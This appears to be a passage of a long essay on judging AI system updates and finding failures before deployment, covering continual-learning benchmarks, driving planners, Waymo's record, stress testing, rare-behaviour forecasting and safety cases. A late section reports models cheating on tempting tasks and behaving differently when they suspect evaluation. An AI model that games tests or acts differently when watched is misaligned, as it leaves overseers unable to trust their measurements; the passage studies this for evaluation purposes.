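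They sorted recorded drives into seven groups by type of scenario, such as following a car, waiting for a pedestrian or standing in traffic, and updated each planner on one group at a time. They tried four update methods:

- Full retraining changes all the planner's weights.
- Adapters are small added modules with under 2% as many weights as the planner, which itself stays frozen.
- Adapters with replay also train on 512 stored examples from each finished group.
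- Adapters with projection remove most of the part of each update that would disturb what the adapters learned from earlier groups.

Each planner and method went through the groups twice in forward order, with different random seeds, and once in reverse, for a total of 24 core runs.

Anyone who judges such an update has to make four choices, often without stating them. The first is whether to test the planner in open or closed loop. In open loop, the planner proposes a path from a recorded situation, and the error is the average distance between that path and the human driver's. In closed loop, the planner drives a simulated car for 20 seconds and gets a score between 0 and 1. The second choice is which version to compare the update with, either the deployed version or, for each group, the version that had just learned it. The third is whether to score only the final version, average the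 scores of all seven versions or take the worst score. The fourth is the stream, meaning the order of the groups and the random seed.

The table gives results for the first forward run. Closed-loop tests used 56 scenarios. "Lost" counts the scenarios that the deployed version passed and the final version failed, and "gained" counts the reverse.

| Version | Closed-loop score | Lost / gained | Open-loop error |
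|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, deployed | 0.528 | – | 3.56 m |
| PlanTF, full retraining | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 5.49 m |
| PlanTF, adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 4.84 m |
| PlanTF, adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 3.03 m |
| PlanTF, adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 4.21 m |
| Diffusion Planner, deployed | 0.823 | – | 2.98 m |
| Diffusion Planner, full retraining | 0.538 | 14 / 3 | 8.37 m |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.318 | 28 / 2 | 11.17 m |
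| Diffusion Planner, adapters with replay | 0.828 | 1 / 2 | 3.84 m |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters with projection | 0.832 | 1 / 3 | 3.91 m |

PlanTF with replay drove worse in closed-loop simulation even though its open-loop error fell by half a metre. An open-loop test starts every plan from a position that a human driver reached. In closed loop, a poor plan puts the car somewhere the human never was, and the next plan has to start from there. Over all 12 PlanTF runs, the final version was better on open-loop error in six and on closed-loop scores in none. Using two versions of the open-loop measure, a rule of releasing every update that lowered the error would have approved seven PlanTF updates, all of which scored below the deployed version in closed loop.

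### How backward transfer can hide a loss

The choice of reference can mislead even when the tester uses closed loop. Number the groups in the order the planner learns them, and let Q(i, j) be the score on group j after update i, with Q(0, j) for the deployed version. For every group,

Q(7, j) − Q(0, j) = [Q(j, j) − Q(0, j)] + [Q(7, j) − Q(j, j)].

The first bracket compares the version that has just learned group j with the deployed version. The second is the change after that. Now average over the seven groups. The second bracket is zero for the last group, because no update follows it, and backward transfer is the average of the other six. So

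final change = change at learning time + (6/7) × backward transfer.

Backward transfer therefore leaves out any loss that is already there when the planner finishes learning a group. Here are the averages over the 12 PlanTF runs, with positive numbers for improvement:

| Measure | Change at learning time | Backward transfer | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score | −0.130 | −0.007 | −0.135 |
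| Open-loop error over 8 seconds | +1.09 m | −1.23 m | about +0.04 m |

In the closed-loop row, −0.130 + (6/7) × (−0.007) gives −0.136, which matches the published final change apart from rounding. A researcher who saw only the backward transfer of −0.007 would report almost no forgetting. But the final version was clearly worse than the deployed one, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.228 to −0.047.

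Backward transfer failed to show a substantial net loss in the other case, but the open-loop row has the opposite problem. Backward transfer looks bad there, even though the planner had first improved by about as much as it later lost. Its final figure, which follows from the identity, is therefore close to its starting one.

A planner could score worse on a group just after training on it than it did when deployed, because earlier updates had already lowered its score on that group. In all 24 runs, updates lowered the average closed-loop score on groups the planner hadn't reached yet, and training on a group usually didn't bring its score back to the deployed level. For PlanTF in the first forward run, the first update accounted for 44–93% of the loss at learning time, depending on the method. That update used a type of scenario on which PlanTF had already trained before "deployment".

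An average change near zero can also hide many changes in individual cases. Between learning a group and the end of the sequence, the PlanTF runs went from passing to failing on old scenarios 116 times, and from failing to passing 117 times. Someone who had learned which situations the planner handled well would have found that it no longer handled many of them well. Part of this change is due to chance, since two runs that differed only in random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

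### The effect of task order

Diffusion Planner with plain adapters kept up with the replay version until its last update, on standing in traffic, which cut its closed-loop score by 0.468. In reverse order, that group of scenarios came first and caused a similar drop, but later updates recovered most of the loss and the final score was 0.776. Replay's final lead over plain adapters was therefore 0.51 in the first forward run and only 0.01 in reverse. Testing only one order would make replay look either essential or nearly useless, depending on which order was used.

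How scores are aggregated matters for the same reason. Plain adapters averaged 0.726 over the seven versions of the first forward run, compared with 0.673 for full retraining, but at the end they scored 0.318 and full retraining scored 0.538. The average is relevant if a company releases every version, because its customers use all seven, but the intermediate scores matter much less if it releases only the last.

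In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied task order more thoroughly, using programs that forecast where other road users will go. They tested four learning methods on four kinds of road layout in all 24 possible orders, three times each, for 288 runs. Order accounted for 65–91% of the variation in backward transfer and in error on newly learned tasks, while the choice of method accounted for 1–3%.

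Nearly all of the effect of task order came from which task was first. The smallest task, merging in city traffic, had 10 to 25 times fewer examples than the others. When it came first, the average error after learning it was 21.5 metres, compared with 1 to 3 metres for any other first task. Later training reduced the error on city merging to about 1 metre, which registered as a large improvement in backward transfer.

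A method can get a high backward transfer by learning its first task badly, and the formula magnifies this effect by giving that task the most weight. Li and colleagues average the change on all earlier tasks after each of stages 2, 3 and 4, and then average the three stages. The first task is the only earlier task at stage 2, one of two at stage 3 and one of three at stage 4, so its weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18, or 61%. If its error drops from 21.5 metres to 1 metre, that adds about 12.5 metres of apparent improvement. In the six orders that began with city merging, plain retraining, which does nothing to prevent forgetting, had the largest average improvement of the four methods, about 15 metres, and the worst starting error, 26.4 metres.

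Which method came first also often depended on chance. For backward transfer and error on new tasks, the leading method's margin over the runner-up was larger than the variation between repeated runs in only 2 to 11 of the 24 orders. Final error ranked the methods more reliably, with a clear leader in 16 or 17 orders.

### How much the driving results show

No update in the core runs of *ContinualDrive* measurably beat the deployed version in closed loop. The researchers calculated 96 intervals for the final change, one for each combination of the 24 runs, two scores and two kinds of simulated traffic, and none was entirely above zero. PlanTF had plenty of room to improve, since its deployed version passed only 32 of the 56 scenarios.

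Performance may have changed even where the interval includes zero, because 56 scenarios were too few to detect small changes reliably. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a change had to be at least about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. The researchers therefore tested the final versions from the first forward runs on 630 scenarios. All eight scored below the deployed version. The two Diffusion Planner versions that had scored slightly above it on the smaller set were slightly below it on the larger one, at 0.820 and 0.829 against 0.851.

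Forgetting explains only part of this. When the researchers trained on all seven groups at once, so that no later training could cause forgetting, PlanTF with full retraining scored 0.480 instead of 0.258. This was a large recovery, but still below the deployed model's 0.528. Even eliminating forgetting entirely might not have produced an update worth releasing. The new data or the training procedure may have been at fault, and a continual learning score would be of little use in detecting that.

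The study doesn't show that updating planners is futile. The researchers made the "stream" by rearranging old recordings, so it doesn't show what a fleet met after release. The group names were also loose. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training examples were of the named type, and the pick-up and drop-off group trained entirely on car parks. Diffusion Planner may have collapsed partly because the researchers trained it without averaging the weights over time, which its official version does. They studied only two planners, and they describe the reversals as proof that reversals can happen, without estimating how often. A few runs with another kind of adapter ended slightly above the deployed version, but the differences were too small for the test to resolve.

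Those limits weaken any general conclusion about driving, but the identity still holds for any system scored this way. Operators who receive only a backward transfer figure can't tell whether the update performs better than their current system.

### Language models and agents

Driving planners are small, specialised networks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead studies a language model, Qwen3-8B, which is open and has 8 billion parameters. It compares eight methods of updating the model to test whether one suits every kind of change. Three of these methods matter most here. Prompt optimization (GEPA) rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. Self-distillation (SDFT) trains the model on new material while keeping its outputs close to its previous ones. Reinforcement learning (GRPO) rewards the model for correct answers.

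| What changed | Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance questions, then biology | Self-distillation | Prompt optimization |
| Particular facts | Four monthly copies of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
| A slow, noisy trend | Share-price moves after annual reports, 2015–2020 | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning, prompt optimization |

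Self-distillation was the only method that finished all three subjects at or above its starting level. The Wikipedia test instead required the model to replace the facts that had changed and leave the others alone. Self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Staying close to its old outputs had helped the model when the subjects changed, but on this test some of those outputs were wrong. Prompt optimization did best on the changed facts, scoring up to 0.24, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning gained less on the changed facts but avoided that drop on the unchanged ones. It did badly on the share-price test, probably because a noisy reward often reinforces the wrong answer.

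In a fourth test, agents carried out chains of steps in a mail program, where each step depended on the last. For example, an agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to a message. A 32-billion-parameter model completed 32.4% of three-step chains unaided and 46.5% with a playbook of advice drawn from earlier attempts. The 8-billion-parameter model went from zero to 40.0% after training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, but completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

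No single ranking would serve all these cases. An operator whose facts change would choose badly by taking the winner from the changing-subjects test. The study used small models, and in most tests they answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the winners may differ for today's leading systems. The reversal in ranking is more likely to last, because keeping old outputs conflicts with replacing them.

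Companies also improve agents without retraining the model, by editing the instructions and software around it. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, asked whether such gains build on each other. They gave three automatic optimizers the same GPT-5.5 agent and 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of jobs done by typing commands. They tested the improved agents on those tasks and on ten new ones, and then let each optimizer work again with all 22. Every agent tried each task twice. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successful attempts:

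| Agent | First 12 tasks | Ten new tasks, before tuning on them | All 22 tasks, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL. This optimizer rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. They credit this check for RELAI-VCL's results and in one place call RELAI-VCL the only optimizer whose gains transferred to new tasks. But Meta Harness succeeded in one more attempt at the new tasks than RELAI-VCL did. The difference between 7 and 10 successes out of 20 could easily be chance, so the counts alone are weak evidence that GEPA made the agent worse at new tasks.

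The text of GEPA's prompt is more convincing evidence, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and much of the added text consisted of lessons about particular tasks. Those lessons could help an agent on the first 12 tasks and help little elsewhere. Meta Harness's gain on the first 12 tasks came from general repairs, such as better handling of badly formed commands. That gain was the smallest of the three, but Meta Harness had the largest gain on the new tasks. Its second round then lowered its total on all 22 tasks from 30 successes to 26. The study is too small to rank the three products, but it gives a plausible example of how tuning can raise a score without improving later work.

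### What success and failure can show

Meinert and colleagues argue that failure on a benchmark like theirs may expose a real problem in an agent, while success supports only the narrow claims that the benchmark tests. They have not yet compared any agents on their benchmark, a simple game in which an agent roams a grid for one continuous lifetime, looking for beans. Salty beans relieve hunger at once but cause thirst ten steps later, so a sensible agent picks up a thirst-quenching bean first. The colours that identify the beans change from region to region, and nothing resets after a mistake.

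An agent that does well in this game has handled one simplified world for a finite time, and it may not have learned anything there. Meinert and colleagues expect that a large enough agent built on a language model could solve the game mostly from prior knowledge. The gain measure in Continual Learning Bench accounts for prior knowledge, but its results still apply only to the tasks tested.

People want to claim that a method copes with changing conditions. That claim is general, so one fair failure refutes it, but no single success can prove it. A test that never brings old conditions back can be harder than real use, so failing it doesn't necessarily refute the claim. Meinert and colleagues also accept that a low score in a complicated environment is hard to interpret, because memory, prediction or planning could each be the cause.

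A narrow claim can still be strong. A factory that changes its products on a known schedule can replay last year's schedule and test whether an updated system beats the deployed one throughout. If it does, that is good evidence for the coming year, as long as the schedule and the machines stay much the same. Narrowness is a much more serious limitation for a driving system that is about to enter a new city.

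### The reply from benchmark builders

Benchmark builders can answer that researchers found these flaws by running tests, and that most have a known remedy. *ContinualDrive* recommends starting from a fixed deployed version, counting the scenarios that this version passed but the updated one fails, running at least three orders, and repeating one of them with a second seed. It also tests on an eighth group, high-speed driving, that no update trains on. With the two best methods, Diffusion Planner forgot little about the seven trained groups, but its open-loop error on high-speed driving rose from 4.7 metres to more than 7. Tests on the trained groups alone would have missed this rise, though some of it may come from the switch to unaveraged weights.

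A fixed test can also become too easy, or favor the methods that researchers developed on it. CLDyB, a benchmark from 2025, chooses its sequence of tasks during the evaluation. It selects tasks on which current methods do poorly and arranges them in a hard order using tree search, which game-playing programs use to look ahead. This makes a high score harder to get by luck or by tuning to a familiar sequence.

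A search for hard sequences is a good way to find and map failures, but it can only test kinds of change that appear in the tasks someone has collected. Its score also comes from a deliberately difficult sequence, and an operator may face a much easier one. To complement such a search, Li and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers state how likely they think each task order is. Operators could then replace those probabilities with their own.

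Defenders can also point to learning systems that work in practice, such as Cursor Tab. Its results are good evidence that continual updates can help, but they don't show that a continual learning benchmark would have predicted which ones would.

### A result that would settle the dispute

None of the studies above ran a direct test, which would copy the design of the ImageNet studies but use updates instead of models. Researchers would collect a few dozen candidate updates for several services and record their benchmark scores in advance. They would then compare each candidate with the deployed version on cases that arrived later, or in a limited live trial, and count serious failures separately from average performance.

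Two results would matter: whether updates with higher benchmark scores do better in use, including at services unlike those the benchmark's designers had in mind, and the score at which an update starts to beat the deployed version. If benchmark scores strongly predict performance in use and the break-even score is similar everywhere, the defenders are right and an operator could rely on the published score. If scores are strongly predictive but the break-even score varies between services, benchmarks would still help in choosing a method, but each operator would have to test the chosen update against its own deployed version. If scores are only weakly predictive, they would be of little use for choosing a method or for deciding whether to replace the deployed version.

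The closest existing evidence points to the middle outcome. It comes from *ContinualDrive*, which compares open-loop error with scores in closed-loop simulation, a stand-in for use. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, changes in the two measures ranked the updates similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet half of the updates improved open-loop error, while none improved the closed-loop score. For Diffusion Planner, the correlation was 0.78, but it fell to 0.29 without the four runs that had collapsed. Open-loop error could therefore identify a disastrous update to that planner but was a poor guide to choosing among the rest.

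## Whether unfamiliar failures can be found before deployment

One objection to mapping a system's failures before relying on it is that nobody can list a failure they haven't thought of. People who favour continual learning conclude that some failures will only appear in use, so a system should be able to learn from them. Those who favour mapping reply that testers can search for failures without knowing beforehand what they will find. Knowing how much a period of testing without failures can prove, and what each search method misses, helps in judging between these views.

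### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the same record. By the same rule, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once needs about 30,000 trials. If one failure does occur in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

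Testing is practical for many uses. By the rule of three, a shop that can tolerate one bad answer in 1,000 needs about 3,000 test conversations without a failure. Testing is much harder when a single failure could kill people. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 copies running day and night for more than 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993 and concluded that testing could not establish such a rate. Running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote doesn't solve the problem, because different programmers tend to make some of the same mistakes.

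Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year by calculating how confident an assessor should be in a system that has not yet failed. If the assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and the system runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. Other evidence, such as a simple design or the history of similar systems, can justify more confidence. But for a target of one failure per billion hours, nearly all the confidence has to come from that other evidence.

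Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

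All these bounds assume that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that conditions in use match those in the test. But failures can cluster, and a thousand trials then provide less information than a thousand independent ones would. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between late 2017 and late 2019 when test cars from four companies in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would have. When the events were treated as independent, Waymo's rate per mile appeared to be falling by about 2% a month. Once the analysis allowed for the extra variation, the researchers couldn't distinguish the trend from no change.

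### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's cars have now driven almost as far as the RAND calculation requires. In 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. With that many crashes, chance alone is unlikely to put the true reduction far outside a range of about 79% to 85%.

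The comparison with human drivers is less certain, since people drive on different roads and at different hours from Waymo's cars, and often don't report minor crashes. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but cautions that they depend on the method. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller but still large difference, with Waymo's cars having 68% fewer crashes per million miles than human drivers, 1.28 against 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

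The RAND bound, by contrast, concerns deaths and requires a record without any. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several cars stopped at a light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. This crash ends the clean record if "failure" means any fatal crash involving a Waymo, but not if it means only one that the Waymo caused.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways on November 11. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the Carscoops article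 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The overall record is good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars, on the mix of roads where they drove, would have prevented many injuries. It provides almost no evidence about freeway closures. The event on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions, according to the company's statement in Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, so it would not appear in a count of injury crashes. The relevant sample size is also the number of closures the cars have met, not the number of miles they have driven. If a fleet has met 300 freeway closures and entered none, the rate of entry could still be as high as 1% per closure by the rule of three, regardless of its mileage elsewhere. Similarly, an average over many places can be poor evidence about any one of them. Carscoops'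 *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the independent study's overall figure.

Waymo enters new markets in stages, with trials on closed courses and then on public roads, and by November its staff knew about the construction zones, so a gap in testing does not fully explain the failure. The state complained that the cars kept entering the zones despite corrective actions and restrictions, and Potter notes that this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. Knowing about the failure had not been enough to prevent it. To be useful, an entry in a failure map must be precise enough for engineers to check that a fix works, or for the operator to keep the system away from the conditions that cause the failure.

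### Listing failures on paper

The oldest systematic method is failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. For each part of a system, engineers write down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, how it would affect the whole system, what signal would reveal it and what control would limit the damage. Many then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiply the three scores and start with the highest product. This ranking can mislead them, because a deadly failure that is rare and easy to spot scores 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, while a moderate nuisance can score 4 × 5 × 4 = 80.

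Pan and colleagues have adapted the method to AI by looking for failures at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the wider network of agents and people in charge. One failure in their table occurs when an agent's memory keeps old or planted records without resolving conflicts between them. The warning sign is that the agent keeps repeating unsupported statements, and the controls filter what enters the memory and let old records expire. A tester who thought only about wrong answers to single questions could easily overlook this failure.

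The wider levels cover failures that arise between parts, which a list of broken parts would miss. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component seems to have failed. They also summarise a simulation in which researchers injected errors into a self-driving system's modules for detecting objects and working out the car's position. A statistical model in which an error in one module could set off errors in another fitted the results better than models that treated each module's errors separately.

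Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) helps a team set out what it knows in a complete and orderly way, but it can't identify failures that no one on the team can imagine. Pan and colleagues propose their table but don't test whether teams that use it catch more failures than teams that don't.

### Letting a program search

Accelerated testing makes failures appear sooner. Pan and colleagues describe a scheme in which testers can run more task cycles, feed in damaged or hostile inputs, or impose harsh conditions such as bad weather and broken tools. Testers then need fewer trials to see a failure, but the failure rate they measure applies to the harsher conditions. Estimating the rate in ordinary use requires a model of how stress and failure are related.

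Adaptive stress testing automates the choice of test conditions. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for systems that prevent aircraft from colliding. Ordinary random testing in a simulator draws disturbances, such as sensor noise and the behaviour of other pilots, at their usual frequencies, so most runs are uneventful. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a higher reward for more probable ones. It also receives a large penalty if a run ends without a failure, though the penalty is smaller if the run came close to one. The program therefore learns to look for the most likely route to a failure.

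Suppose a simulated car can crash either because other drivers make three common mistakes, each with a probability of 0.1, or because one driver swerves, with a probability of one in a million. The rewards for probability add up to 3 ln 0.1 = −6.9 for the first route and ln 0.000001 = −13.8 for the second, so the search favors the first. That route is 1,000 times as likely, and engineers would usually want to know about it sooner.

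Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and found sequences of events that ended in near mid-air collisions. Another version of the method searches for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. An operator could use it to find cases that the deployed system handles but a proposed update doesn't.

The search finds unfamiliar failures because it can combine ordinary events in ways no engineer would have thought of. But it can use only what the simulator contains. If every simulated construction zone has a neat row of cones, the search will never produce one marked by a single parked truck. Its estimates of which failures are likely also depend on probabilities the simulator's designers supplied. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a rule-of-three bound on the failure rate, because its trials were not random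 draws from the conditions of use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A language model can give a different answer each time someone asks the same question, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next thousand will be safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the share of answers that show a particular unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced the behaviour can still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The highest probabilities among the test queries provide most of the information about what will happen when far more people use the model.

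Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for many kinds of distribution, −log Q(n) should follow a power law in n once n is large. In other words, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Here is an example with invented numbers, based on a test of 1,000 queries:

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
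|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In base 10, −log Q is 6 in the first row and 4 in the second, or two thirds as large. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 2.67 and then 1.78, which corresponds to a Q of about 1 in 60. A developer who saw no bad answers in a small test would therefore learn that the worst of 100,000 queries may well produce a bad answer within 60 attempts. The real method fits a line through the ten highest values instead of two points.

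Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low makes a developer overconfident, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

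The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be among the top ten. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of queries. They also drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source, so they didn't study distribution shift. Someone also has to name the unwanted behaviour and build a way to recognise it before the method can be used, so it can predict how often a model will explain how to make chlorine gas but can't reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to check for.

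Measuring small probabilities by brute force takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why it is worth doing. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training, and compared the results from one answer per request with those from 10,000.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one attempt | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts |
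|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A one-answer test puts four of these models within 1.3 points of each other. Over 10,000 answers, the same four are 56 points apart.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model misbehaves without taking 10,000 samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original model is 1/2,000 as likely to write each of those answers. The estimated rate for the original is then (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. With direct sampling, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one such answer. In their experiments, the method matched estimates from direct sampling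 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. An accurate risk estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the wordings users will choose. Angell and colleagues deal with this by measuring many queries and extrapolating to unseen ones, which again assumes that the unseen queries are similar.

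### Predicting failure from what a task demands

Testers might be able to predict a system's failures on new tasks by measuring its abilities instead of its performance on particular tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to the high jump. If an athlete has cleared 85% of their jumps, it is hard to predict the next result without knowing the heights. But someone who knows that the athlete can clear two metres can predict that they will fail at three, even if nobody has ever set the bar that high.

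Their method rates test questions on 18 abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model uses written rules to score how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 for none to 5 for a level that few people reach. A system's right and wrong answers then show the level at which it starts to fail on each ability. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems in this way and asked 410 employees in six fields which abilities mattered most in their work. The systems' results varied more between abilities than between model families, so switching suppliers may do little about a particular weakness.

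If the profiles work as intended, they could predict a failure on a task that appears in no test, which none of the other methods is meant to do. The evidence so far is limited, because Prunty and colleagues checked their estimates on artificial agents whose true abilities they had set themselves and did not test whether the profiles predict failures on new real tasks. The employees also rated how important each ability was, not how much of it a task required. Suppose a job depends 90% on memory and 10% on spatial reasoning, and a system has level 4 in memory and level 1 in spatial reasoning. Its weighted average of 3.7 out of 5 looks suitable, but it will fail every task in the job that needs spatial reasoning at level 3. Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a replacement for the pilot. The profiles would also miss any ability that is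 not on the list of 18.

### When a test differs from use

Some failures take longer to develop than a test lasts. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out that an attacker can spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages, and that an agent may store a false record in one session and act on it weeks later. A test that starts afresh after every question can't detect either. The paper is a perspective piece that organises other people's findings, so it doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

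A newer difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the test no longer matches the conditions of deployment, and the results describe only how the model behaves when tested. In tests by a UK government body, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

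A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines the test only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this change in a small experiment. The researcher took a task designed to tempt a model into cheating and added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice, who calls the findings very tentative, chose the added sentence because it had been the most revealing change in earlier work. If the effect is general, a developer whose tests are as obvious as that sentence would underestimate cheating by a factor of nearly five.

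Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company reported almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the audit results are too favourable or by how much.

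Running ten times as many trials would make the rule-of-three bound ten times smaller but would not reduce this error. Developers can instead make tests harder to distinguish from real work, or run the same task with and without signs that it is a test and report the difference.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

These methods cannot rule out unlisted failures. A developer who wants to deploy a system anyway has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a safety case sets out that argument with its evidence. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, called a reliability case, before giving an AI system more autonomy.

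Here is a skeleton for an invented driverless shuttle that is to run for one year. Each bound comes from the rule of three.

| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle carries passengers for a year at an acceptable risk of serious injury | The regulator decides what is acceptable |
| Operating envelope | One city route, in daylight, without snow, at up to 20 mph, for 5,000 trips | The shuttle can't start a trip outside these limits |
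| Known failure mode | It enters a closed lane, and the route should have about 200 closures a year | No entries in 3,000 staged closures, so at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Fallback | A remote operator stops it | No failures in 300 closed-lane drills, so at most 1 in 100 |
| Residual unknowns | Failures of a kind that nobody has listed | None in 30,000 trips with a safety driver, so at most 1 in 10,000 |
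| Expiry | New software, a new route or any unlisted failure | Service stops until a review |

The case allows for up to 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 entries into closed lanes during the year. If the operator misses at most one in 100, up to 0.002 entries would go unstopped. Unlisted failures could occur up to 5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 times, 250 times the limit for unstopped entries. These are upper limits, not predictions, but the developer can use them to see where more work would be useful. Another 3,000 staged closures would barely change the total risk. More supervised trips would lower the limit on unlisted failures, and a slower shuttle would make them less harmful.

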